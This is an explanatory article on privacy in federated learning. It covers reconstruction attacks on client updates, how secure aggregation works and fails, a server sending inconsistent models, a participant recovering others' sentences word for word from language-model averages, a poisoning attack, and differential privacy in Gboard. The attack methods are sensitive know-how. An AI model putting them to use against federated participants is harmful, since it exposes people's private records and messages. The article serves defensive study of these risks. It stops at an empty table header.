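Whether a laboratory attack threatens a real system depends on which of the attack's conditions the system meets. Systems that train across phones differ from those that train across organisations on almost all of these conditions.

| What attacks often need | Phones training a keyboard model | Organisations training on records |
|---|---|---|
| A separate update from one client | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides it | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides it; with two members, each can also work out the other's |
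| A fully connected first layer | No, but the word table leaks in its own way | Often |
| A small batch | Yes for the batch in each local step; a phone's whole text is larger | Usually not if a member trains on all its records at once |
| One local training step | No under federated averaging | Depends on what the members agree |
| An untrained model | Only for phones in the earliest rounds | Yes, at the start, if the model is not pre-trained |
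| The same client in many rounds | Rarely | Yes |
| Known labels | The update reveals the next word | Often few possible values, so easy to guess |

Taking several local steps is the main practical obstacle to reconstruction. The server receives only the total change in the weights, and each step after the first used a slightly different model that the server never had. Guo and colleagues concluded that federated averaging by itself resists search-based attacks. It did not stop *SPEAR++*, which recovered 92% of batches of 150 photographs after 75 local steps, although with a small step size and a looser standard of success than in the single-step tests. Extra steps protect the word table even less, because ordinary local training leaves the rows of unused words unchanged however many steps the phone takes.

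The server also controls some of these conditions. It sends out the training program along with the weights, so a malicious server could instruct a device to take a single step on a small batch, or send it an untrained model late in training. The sceptics' results hold for an honest-but-curious server, which could do neither.

Phones differ most from institutions such as hospitals and banks in how often they participate. The attack by Diana and colleagues needs a dozen rounds with the same client, so it can't be used against a phone that joins a task only once. A hospital or bank joins every round, including the first, when the model may still have random weights. Its data are usually tables, for which fully connected networks are a common choice.

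In a Swedish pilot with these features, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would need to return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, and that another participant might be able to reconstruct it, though not easily. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues present this as a warning against overestimating the risk and report that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to the technology. But their experiments covered only images. The attacks published in 2026 show that tables of records can leak completely, under conditions that a two-member federation comes closer to meeting than a phone does.

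## Hiding each update: secure aggregation and its limits

The server can most easily reconstruct a client's data when it sees that client's update alone, but federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones, which cannot contact one another directly.

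### Masks that cancel

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 5, 3 and 9 for one weight, and the server needs the total, 17. Each pair of phones first agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. The alphabetically earlier phone in the pair adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it. Suppose the masks are 12 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and −7 for B and C.

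| Phone | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 12 + 4 | 21 |
| B | 3 | − 12 + (−7) | −16 |
| C | 9 | − 4 − (−7) | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. The individual messages do not reveal the values, because phones holding 0, 0 and 17, with masks of 12, 9 and −4, would have sent the same three messages. So would phones holding any other values that add up to 17, with suitable masks.

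With small masks, an unusually large message would still suggest a large value. The real protocol therefore rounds updates to whole numbers and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve. With a limit of 100, B sends 84 instead of −16, and the total of 117 wraps to 17. If each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever the phone's value.

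Each pair of phones needs a mask for every weight in the model, and exchanging all these masks would take far more bandwidth than sending the updates. Instead, each pair agrees on one short secret, which both phones expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They agree on the secret through Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Every phone generates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Phone A combines its secret key with phone B's public key, B does the reverse, and both get the same number. The server has only the public keys, so it cannot feasibly compute that number.

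### Phones that drop out

If C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection, the server receives 21 and −16, which add up to 5. The true sum for A and B is 8, but the masks they share with C, 4 and −7, have not been canceled. The server could ask for these masks, but A and B might go offline too.

Each phone therefore splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other phone. Any *t* shares are enough to rebuild the key, and fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. If *t* is 2, the phone can hide the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and hand out other points on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible height. Larger values of *t* use curves instead of lines. When C disappears, the remaining phones send their shares of its key to the server,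 which rebuilds the key, recomputes C's masks and corrects the total to 8.

This repair creates a new danger if C's message was only late. When the message arrives, the server can remove the masks it has recomputed, 12 + 4 − 7 = 9, and read C's value. A malicious server could get the same result by lying about who has dropped out. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits that into shares too. If C's own mask is 20, it sends 32. For each phone, the others will reveal either the shares of its secret key or the shares of its own mask, but never both. A server that rebuilds C's key and then receives the late message gets 32 + 4 − 7 = 29, which still hides the 9.

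The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Each phone sends the server its public keys, and the server distributes them.
2. Each phone splits its secret key and its own mask into shares, encrypts one of each for every other phone, and sends them through the server.
3. Each phone sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates have arrived. To guard against a malicious server, the phones sign this list and check that at least *t* of them signed the same one.
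5. The phones reveal the shares that the server needs, and it removes the leftover masks.

If fewer than *t* phones remain at any stage, the protocol stops and the server learns nothing. With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each phone transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Handling dropouts is the main burden on the server. In a test with 1,000 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers each, the server's computation took about 5 seconds when every client stayed and nearly 7 minutes when 30% dropped out.

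### What the protocol guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that someone who knew only the sum of at least *t* clients' updates could have generated everything an honest-but-curious server sees, so the server learns nothing beyond that sum. If the server pools its knowledge with fewer than *t* of the clients, it learns only the sum of the other clients' updates. The proof assumes that no one can break the underlying cryptography, including Diffie–Hellman.

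Against a malicious server, the threshold *t* must be more than half the group. The server could send some phones a list showing that C has dropped out and others a list showing that C is still present, to collect both kinds of shares. Each list needs *t* signatures and an honest phone signs only one, so two conflicting lists cannot both pass. In a group of 1,000, the threshold is 501 if the server acts alone. If up to 333 phones collude with it, the threshold rises to 667, and the sum covers at least 334 honest phones.

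The phones must also know that the public keys they receive belong to real phones. Otherwise the server could invent every participant except one, collect all of that phone's shares and read its update. The proof therefore assumes a trusted register of keys, or a server that behaves honestly while distributing them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) argued in an earlier version of the work, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, that this weakness was tolerable for phones because the code for the key exchange is small enough for outsiders to audit, and because an intruder who takes over the server after the exchange gains nothing, even from complete logs.

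Secure aggregation makes federated learning a much better example of data minimization, because the server receives only the total it needs. For the weighting, the server also needs only the total number of training examples, so no phone has to disclose how much its owner types. Users no longer need to rely on a company's promise to discard individual updates unread, but they still rely on the software on their phones, which often comes from the same company.

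Secure aggregation does not anonymize the result. Apart from rounding, the sum is the same as it would be without the protocol, and so is anything the model memorizes from it. In the 2016 paper's keyboard example, the server learns that at least one person in the group typed a certain word, but not who. If the word is a rare surname, that may be enough to identify someone.

### What a sum can still reveal

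If a sum covers only two clients, each can subtract its own update and recover the other's. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that reconstruction becomes harder with a few more clients but can still succeed. They attacked a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. The clients trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save bandwidth that also gives an attacker less information.

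The server in their attack followed the protocol, but it had chosen a model design with extra trainable numbers that encode each patch's position, and the gradients of these numbers helped it put the patches in the right places. It also used an image generator trained on similar pictures to keep its guesses realistic. The researchers measured structural similarity between each reconstruction and the original, where 1 means identical. For one small colour photograph from one client, the average was 0.79. With secure aggregation over four clients that each trained on one photograph, it was 0.59, and some of the pictures were still recognizable. With four photographs per client, it fell to 0.25.

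These figures are expected, because one-step updates add up to the gradient of one large batch. Four photographs in one client's batch gave a score of 0.63, about the same as one photograph from each of four clients. Secure aggregation therefore hinders reconstruction about as much as a larger batch would. This defence is strong for an image transformer but weaker for networks that begin with a fully connected layer. *SPEAR++* reconstructed batches of 150 photographs, which could equally have come from 15 clients with ten each. The server would not know which client had supplied which photograph, and larger groups make reconstruction harder.

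Membership inference is easier for the attacker, who only needs to work out whether particular data contributed to the sum. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an even simpler task, in which the server knows that a client sent one of two possible updates and tries to tell from the sum which one. They tested the first training round with groups of 60, 70 and 90 clients and very small models, with 210 weights for census records and 7,850 for handwritten digits. For the census records, the server could keep both error rates, for wrongly rejecting the first update and for wrongly accepting it, as low as 0.5%. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

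Larger groups help so little because the attacker can combine evidence from every weight. The other clients' updates act as random noise around the target's. In any single weight, this noise may drown out the difference between the two candidates, but thousands of weights that each lean slightly towards the right answer add up to a confident verdict. Ngo and colleagues estimate that the distance between the two possibilities, measured in units of the noise, is at least

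2 × √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of weights and *n* the number of other clients. This applies to the two most different updates that a client could send. At a distance of 1, the server would err about 31% of the time in each direction, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Even this modest protection would take four clients per weight, or 5.6 million phones for Gboard's first federated next-word model with its 1.4 million weights. Gboard's early rounds had about a hundred.

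The test favours the attacker, however. The server already had both candidate updates, which the researchers had picked to be as different as possible, and it could simulate what typical clients send. Someone without such candidates could not use this method to read a stranger's messages from the sum. Still, the result shows that secure aggregation cannot guarantee that one person's contribution makes no detectable difference. Adding random noise to the sum can limit that difference, which is how Gboard later obtained its formal privacy limit.

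A server can learn more over repeated rounds because the membership of the group changes. If the values of phones A, B and C stayed at 5, 3 and 9 while the server collected the sums for A and B (8), A and C (14), and B and C (12), it could solve for all three. Real updates change as the model improves, so this calculation fails. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) instead separates out a few features of the updates, not whole updates, and combines the evidence from many rounds. The method suits clients that train in most rounds and miss a few, as a hospital or bank might.

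Full participation also mattered in a federation of pharmaceutical companies. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) acknowledged that a malicious member could learn that some company had trained on a particular example, but not which company, provided that all of them took part in every round. The project judged the remaining risks acceptable once contracts were also in place.

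Secure aggregation also has no effect on what the finished result reveals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) therefore includes a membership test of its method, which lets hospitals and laboratories analyse immune cells jointly. The method condenses donors' data into a few shared patterns. The patterns tend to fit the donors' data more closely than outsiders' data, so an attacker who has someone's measurements can check the fit to guess whether that person was a donor.

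### A server that sends out different models

The proof for a malicious server covers everything the server does inside the aggregation protocol, but not which models it sends clients to train beforehand. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can defeat secure aggregation through the models it sends, without breaking the cryptography.

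The server sends the real model to the person it is targeting and an altered one to everyone else. The altered model's neurons are inactive for any input, so its gradient is always zero. If A is the target in the three-phone example, B and C contribute 0 instead of 3 and 9. The masks still cancel, and the server receives a correct total of 5, which is A's update. Increasing the group to a million phones would not help, since the others would all contribute zero. The server also knows whose update it has, so the target loses the anonymity of the group as well.

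The other phones could easily detect that their updates were all zeros, so Pasquini and colleagues built a less conspicuous version of the attack, in which almost all of the model trains normally. The server sets two of the model's weights so that, on the target's phone, they receive a gradient only if the training data contain a particular picture. On every other phone, it sets them to receive no gradient. After aggregation, the server checks the values for those two weights to tell whether the target's batch contained the picture. In tests on a small image network, this was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures, and more than 96% accurate in the worst case. The errors were false alarms, often caused by similar pictures. The server could also set the weights to detect a whole category, such as red cars.

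The attack depends on clients receiving different models, so the natural defence is to check that they all have the same one. Each client could sign a short digital fingerprint of its model and compare it with the others'. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a later survey, also recommends this check. It sometimes requires an extra round of messages, which is a burden for phones that may go offline. Pasquini and colleagues proposed an alternative with less overhead, in which each pair of phones derives its mask from both its shared secret and the model it received. If two phones hold different models, their masks no longer cancel, and the server gets a meaningless total.

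Both defences need the trusted register of keys, and neither stops a server from sending everyone the same manipulated model. In principle, Diana and colleagues' attack on tables of records would work equally well on the summed updates of many clients that each take one step, although the server would not learn whose records they were. Clients would have to inspect the model to prevent this. Some federations let slow clients train on older versions of the model, so clients' models differ by design. Pasquini and colleagues describe an efficient defence for that case as an open problem.

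### One message per phone

The original protocol also requires phones to stay online for several exchanges. Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that this requirement has limited the technique's use. Newer protocols let each phone send a single message and go offline.

Some forms of encryption allow a server to add up messages without decrypting them. In a simplified version, user A hides the value 5 by adding a key of 30 and sends 35, user B hides 3 with a key of 40 and sends 43, and user C hides 9 with a key of 25 and sends 34. The messages add up to 112 and the keys to 95, so the server needs only the total of the keys to get 17, the sum of the users' values. A small committee can hold shares of the keys and release only their total. Users then have to trust that not too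 many committee members collude.

*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) follows this one-message approach with a single server and lets clients come and go freely. It relies on a committee to verify that the server has aggregated correctly, and *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the committee's work. *DisAgg*, another recent protocol, has a small committee of clients add the updates in place of the server. It is meant for an honest-but-curious server.

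The system that Gascón and Raykova announced for Google in May 2026 combines a one-message protocol with protected hardware. The server's part runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated section of a computer that can prove which program it is running, so phones can get evidence that the server is running the published code. Researchers regularly find ways to extract information from such hardware, so encryption provides a second barrier by keeping each individual contribution encrypted even inside the protected area. Committees of phones help decrypt the total, which already has noise added.

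Google's first use for the system is measuring how well Android's on-device safety features work, for example how often a classifier catches a real threat. This requires statistics rather than a trained model. Gascón and Raykova say they are exploring which other computations the design could support.

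## One participant reading others' sentences: an experiment of November 2026

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, but not the average of the updates. In ordinary federated learning, every participant receives that average as part of the new shared model. A participant who keeps the old model can compare it with the new one to work out the average update, then search it for other people's data.

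Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, ran such a search on language models. Their honest-but-curious attacker trains on its own text, sends in a correct update and receives only what every other participant receives. It never sees anyone else's update and gets no help from the server. In the test they describe most fully, it recovered 100 of the other participants' 128 sentences word for word from a single round of training.

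### From two models to the others' average

Suppose five participants train together with a step size of 0.1, and one weight of the shared model falls from 1.00 to 0.94 during a round. The average gradient was therefore 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6, and the five gradients add up to 3.0. If the attacker's own gradient was 0.2, the other four add up to 2.8 and average 0.7. By repeating this calculation for every weight, the attacker gets the exact average of the others' gradients.

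Researchers have known about leakage between participants for almost as long as federated learning has existed. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), a participant trained an image generator alongside the shared model and produced pictures that resembled other people's training data. Melis, Song and colleagues objected in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) that such pictures show only what a category generally looks like, so a generated woman's face does not show whether a particular woman's photograph was in the data.

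Melis and colleagues instead subtracted the attacker's own update, as above, and looked for traces of actual data. In a federation of two, they tested whether the attacker could tell if a particular person's record of visited places was in the other participant's data. The attacker missed no such record. When the other participant trained on batches of 100 records, 99% of the attacker's positive answers were correct, but with batches of 2,000, only 62% were. The attacker could also detect when photographs of a certain person entered the training data of a model trained to tell men from women. Inferences from photographs weakened with more than about a dozen participants. None of these attacks produced a readable sentence.

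### The earlier barrier

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack in which a server checks whether a token's list could be part of the mixture that forms an early layer's gradient.

If the lists had only three numbers, each token would be an arrow in ordinary space. The arrows of two tokens span a plane, and the arrow of a token that the client did not use will almost certainly point out of that plane. Three arrows that don't all lie in one plane span the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the check and the server learns nothing from it.

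The check therefore works only while the gradient covers fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension, so models with a larger hidden dimension leak more. On batches of 128 film-review sentences, the attack in *DAGER* scored 0 out of 100 for word overlap against GPT-2 (hidden dimension 768) and 99.7 against a Llama-2 model (4,096).

The ratio of tokens in the average to the hidden dimension thus indicates how difficult recovery is, and averaging over several participants soon pushes it above 1. If four participants each contribute 32 sentences of 16 tokens, the average covers 4 × 32 × 16 = 2,048 tokens, about 2.7 times a hidden dimension of 768. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) had already shown that a server could still recover meaningful text from averages of up to 128 sentences, but with errors.

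### Removing the sentences already found

Shrikanth and colleagues get past the barrier by removing each sentence from the average once they find it. The attacker reads the other participants' tokens from the changed rows of the word table and combines them into many candidate sentences, guided by the gradients at the model's output and by how likely each sentence is under the model. Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker tests each one by computing the gradient it would have contributed and checking whether the average contains it.

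Suppose the other participants trained on "Call the clinic before noon" and "Call the office". The table below reduces each row of the word table to a single number. The last word of each sentence is missing because the model predicts it but never receives it as input.

| Row | From "Call the clinic before noon" | From "Call the office" | Total | Total after subtracting the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
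| call | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| the | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| clinic | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| before | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker accepts a candidate sentence if at least two rows match. It computes that the clinic sentence would contribute 3, 4, 6 and 2. The rows for "clinic" and "before" match, so it accepts the sentence. The office sentence would contribute 2 and 1, but both of its rows contain 5, so it fails at first. After the attacker subtracts the clinic sentence's contribution, those rows contain 2 and 1, and the office sentence passes.

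In the real attack each row holds hundreds of numbers. The attacker accepts a sentence only if at least three of its tokens match, including one near its end, to avoid accepting a fragment. The test is strict because subtracting a sentence that was never there would add errors to the average. The attacker repeats the cycle on the same average until a pass finds nothing new.

The method can also handle more tokens than the check in *DAGER* because it uses a wider layer of the network, where the limit depends on the number of distinct tokens rather than the total. In one test setting, the 2,048 tokens included only 921 distinct ones.

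### What the attacker recovered

The experiment used the language models Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The private texts were film reviews, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and medical writing from the PubMed database. The averages were taken over 256 to 65,536 tokens. A "sentence" here is a text cut off at a fixed number of tokens, often 16.

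In a test with Pythia-160M and film reviews, four other participants contributed 32 sentences each. The attacker recovered 51 of these 128 sentences in the first pass and another 49 in seven further passes that used subtraction. All 100 accepted sentences were correct. With the same numbers of participants and tokens, the attacker recovered 123 of 128 email texts and 117 of 128 medical texts. The recovered emails included a street address, telephone numbers and a remark about a visit to a named doctor.

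The attack takes little computing time. On a single data-centre graphics processor, it took 11 to 19 minutes to process averages of 64 sentences with the two Pythia models.

In the paper's main result, the attacker recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The only tested setting with a ratio of exactly four used GPT-J-6B and 16 participants, each with 64 sentences of 16 tokens. The 80.2% figure probably comes from that setting, which would mean the attacker recovered about 820 of 1,024 sentences.

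Three earlier attacks, including those of *DAGER* and Li and Li, recovered no exact sentence in any setting, even below the barrier. This comparison is harsh on the earlier attacks. When a model learns to predict the next token, *DAGER*'s attack cannot recover a sentence's last token, so a sentence that is otherwise perfect counts as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to rebuild Li and Li's attack from its published description. The new attack still did better in almost all settings on measures that credit partly correct text.

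### Where recovery fails

Recovery falls steeply as the average grows. These are the numbers of sentences recovered exactly with Pythia-160M:

| Sentences in the average | Tokens | Ratio to hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 2.7 | 100 | 123 | 117 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 10.7 | 42 | 48 | 76 |

At still higher ratios, recovery approaches zero. Adding participants and adding sentences per participant had almost the same effect. With 512 very short reviews in the average, the attacker recovered 43.2% when the team varied the number of participants and 40.8% when it varied the batch size.

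Longer texts also cause mistakes. With 32 emails in the average, the attacker recovered all of them when the team cut each one to between 16 and 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, only 80% of the texts it accepted were correct. At 96 tokens, 66.7% were correct, and an attacker without access to the originals could not tell which ones were wrong.

The full method needs models with a parallel-residual design, in which the two main parts of each block process the same input. Pythia and GPT-J have this design, but in many other language models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral, one part processes the output of the other. In twelve tests against GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were correct. The data contained more than 2,200 sentences. Against a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, the reduced version recovered 7 of 32 short reviews. GPT-2 also uses the same table for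 input and output, which makes it harder to tell which tokens the other participants typed. Small models meant for phones often do the same.

The attacker recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales the average separately for each weight before applying it. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack adapted to FedAdam might still succeed.

Phones are poor targets for these reasons, and they are also poor attackers. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a client can inspect only the models it receives in rounds it joins, so a phone that takes part once has no two successive models to compare. Each average also covers far too many sentences. Gboard's first federated next-word model trained on about 200,000 sentences per round, while the largest average in the experiment covered 4,096.

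A hospital or law firm in a small federation receives every version of the model. Its partners' exposure depends mainly on how much text they process between exchanges. If each partner sends an update after a few dozen short notes, the ratio may be low enough for this attack. If each first works through thousands of documents, the ratio is probably too high. Extra local training steps alone gave no protection, as recovery was unchanged across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates.

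The attacker does not learn who wrote a recovered sentence, but in a federation of two, the writer must be the other member. In larger federations, the content may identify the writer. Melis and colleagues point out that if a person's photographs first appear in the training data just after a new member joins, they probably came from that member.

### Other routes for a curious participant

A participant can also query the shared model directly. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four participants fine-tune Llama models on Enron emails for 60 rounds. The researchers gave the shared model the first 80% of an email and let it complete the rest. With the 8-billion-weight model, about 1.5% of completions in the last ten rounds were nearly identical to the original. Among the best 30% of its reconstructions at the end of training,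 44 of 118 personal details, such as names and phone numbers, were correct. Favouring words that had become more likely since the previous round increased the leakage by 13.4%. This method is much less exact than subtraction, but it worked even though each participant took 200 training steps per round.

Participants who break the rules can extract more. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one malicious member out of ten trained on specially written text that made the shared model reveal the others' secrets, while the model's scores on standard tests barely changed. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) found that some standard defences against manipulated updates can increase such leakage.

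### What stops the attack

Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, because the attacker uses only the average. The protocol still keeps the server from learning anything beyond the sum, but here the sentences can be recovered from the sum. A server that receives only the sum could run the same attack without having to subtract an update of its own. The protocol's rounding might disrupt an attack that depends on close matches, but engineers choose the rounding to keep the sum accurate, not to hide it.

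Clipping, which caps the overall size of an update, made no difference either. The attacker still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, because clipping shrinks all the numbers in an update by the same factor and the attacker's test already allows for an unknown scale.

Random noise did stop exact recovery, which fell from 100 sentences to none at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues added to the shared gradients. They did not report how the noise affected accuracy, and it may have worked mainly because this attack is easy to disrupt. Small numerical errors easily upset methods that accept or reject tokens by exact checks, as *TIGER* (2026) notes of an earlier one, and an attacker content with approximate text might tolerate more noise. Formal guarantees require noise calibrated to the largest contribution anyone can make. This reduces accuracy more in a small federation, where there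 are fewer other contributions to help hide each member's. When Melis and colleagues tried to protect whole participants in this way, the model failed to train with any number of participants up to 30. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that noise reduced the leakage from their Llama models but made them fit the training data less well.

Another option is to keep the average from the participants too. Homomorphic encryption lets computers calculate with numbers without decrypting them, but in some federated systems that use it, participants still receive the shared update in readable form. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the model encrypted throughout training. Participants then cannot compare successive models, but nobody can easily see whether training is going wrong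 or when to stop. The design therefore releases occasional copies for inspection, along with the final model, and adds noise to each copy because encryption no longer protects a model once someone decrypts it.

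## Limiting what the model reveals: differential privacy in Gboard

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but leaves the finished model, including anything it has memorized, essentially unchanged. Differential privacy limits what the model itself can reveal.

### Why averaging does not prevent memorization

Averaging over thousands of phones obscures one person's habits with common words, because many people's updates change the same weights. But only phones whose owners typed a rare surname change its row in the word table, so other phones' updates don't offset those changes. Although dividing by the number of phones makes each change small, a phone that returns with the same text moves the row further in the same direction.

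*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a test for this kind of unintended memorization, in which a network retains training text that has nothing to do with its task. Researchers plant random sequences, called canaries, in the training data and measure how highly the trained model ranks them by probability. For a random four-digit code, they can rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. The planted code ranks near the top if the model has memorized it, and about 5,000th on average if it has not.

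Federated training reduces memorization but does not remove it. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) reports an experiment that gave language models the beginnings of training texts and compared their continuations with the real endings. After ten rounds, federated models reproduced less text than a model trained on the pooled data, but their continuations were still closer to the originals than an untrained model's. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have extracted exact copies of training data from commercial language models just by querying them.

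### The definition

Differential privacy compares two versions of the same training run. In one, *D*, every phone contributes as usual. In the other, *D*′, one phone's contribution is always zero. Let *M* be the training procedure, which includes random noise, and let *S* be any set of possible finished models. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every choice of *S*, of the phone and of the data on all the phones,

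Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The privacy budget *ε* limits how much one phone can change the probability of any result. The second number, *δ*, is a small allowance for rare results that break this limit. Google uses a *δ* of 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

For example, let *S* be the set of models that would suggest a certain person's address to strangers. Suppose training without that person's phone has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model. If training includes the phone and *ε* is 1, the chance is at most about 2.7 in a million, because e is about 2.7. The limit applies to anything that anyone later computes from the model, however much they know. Gboard's Smart Compose feature, which reuses the next-word model, therefore needs no privacy budget of its own.

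The comparison must remove all of a phone's training data. A weaker version, example-level privacy, compares runs that differ in a single training example. It would offer little to someone who types the same address every day, because deleting one sentence leaves all the others. As McMahan and Thakurta (2022) note in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, federated learning makes the stronger version convenient because each phone has already condensed its owner's text into a single update. Gboard's guarantee strictly covers a device rather than a person, so it is weaker for someone who trains the model from two phones and stronger for each member of a family that shares a tablet.

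### Clipping and noise

Training meets the definition in two steps. The first, clipping, limits the size of each phone's update. An update is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length exceeds a limit *C*, the phone shrinks the whole update to fit:

clipped update = update × min(1, *C* / length)

If the limit on an update's length is 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Its direction stays the same, and the same limit applies to every phone.

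In the second step, the server adds random noise from a bell curve to every weight's total. Gboard's usual settings were 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7, meaning the noise's standard deviation is seven times the clipping limit. One phone can therefore move the sum by at most a seventh of a standard deviation. Pillutla and colleagues show that detecting a phone's presence in such a sum is no easier than telling apart two bell curves whose centres are that far apart. An attacker who starts with even odds would guess correctly whether the phone took part at most 53% of the time.

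A change that many phones share survives the noise. If all 6,500 phones raise one weight by 0.01, the total is 65, about nine times the noise. If only one phone does, the noise is 700 times larger than its contribution.

Using more phones in each round therefore allows more noise at the same accuracy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average and the quality of the finished models were almost the same, but in the larger rounds the noise added was about 13 times larger relative to the most any one phone could contribute.

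### Phones that take part more than once

Each round in which a phone takes part gives an attacker another noisy look at its data, and averaging several looks cancels some of the noise. With fresh noise each time, four rounds double the distance between the two bell curves, from one seventh to two sevenths. Google's researchers mostly track this with another measure of the privacy budget, *ρ*, which for bell-curve noise is half the square of that distance. One round at a multiplier of 7 has a *ρ* of 1/98, or about 0.01, and because *ρ* adds up across rounds, four rounds have a *ρ* of about 0.04.

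Data centres typically limit the total privacy loss by choosing each round's examples at random. An attacker then does not know whether a person's data were used in a particular round, so less noise is needed. This does not work well with phones, because the server can use only whichever are available. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available, so the server has to use all of them. Google deployed clipping and noise on phones in 2020, but without random sampling the method had no meaningful formal guarantee.

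DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) presented in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, does not need random sampling. Because a model's weights depend on the running total of all updates so far, the method needs this total to be accurate, but not the individual rounds. If every round adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 7, the noise in the total grows to a standard deviation of 7 × √2,000, or about 313, after 2,000 rounds.

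DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of rounds instead. Over eight rounds, it makes a noisy total for each single round, each pair, each group of four and all eight. The total after seven rounds is the block for rounds 1–4 plus the block for rounds 5–6 plus round 7, so it contains three portions of noise instead of seven. After 2,000 rounds, six blocks are enough (1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 16), and the noise falls from 313 to 7 × √6, or about 17.

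However, each update now appears in up to 11 blocks, which multiplies the privacy loss by 11. Restoring the original privacy level for a phone that takes part once means raising the noise by a factor of √11, to about 57 in the total, which is still less than a fifth of 313. In effect, the server adds noise to one update and subtracts some of it from a later one. Later versions of the algorithm compute the best pattern of cancellation numerically. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that switching one Gboard model to such a version cut *ρ* from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged.

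The method works with phones that arrive in any order, but it still needs a limit on how often each one returns. After a phone contributes to a model, a timer on the phone makes it wait a fixed period, between one and six days, before it can contribute to that model again. For US English, Xu and colleagues lengthened the wait from two days to six and roughly halved the number of rounds. These changes reduced the maximum number of times a phone could take part from seven to two, and *ρ* fell from 1.31 to 0.25.

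### The Gboard record

The Spanish next-word model of February 2022 was the first to use DP-FTRL in production. It trained for 2,000 rounds over six days. Each round used 6,500 phones, and each phone took part at most once a day. Its privacy budget was a *ρ* of 0.81, or an *ε* of 8.9. By February 2024, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with formal guarantees, in at least seven languages and fifteen countries. Xu and Zhang (2024) reported values of *ε* from 0.994 to 13.69, all at a *δ* of 10⁻¹⁰, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*.

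The differences come largely from the number of people who use each language version:

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Phones per round | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | *ρ* | *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
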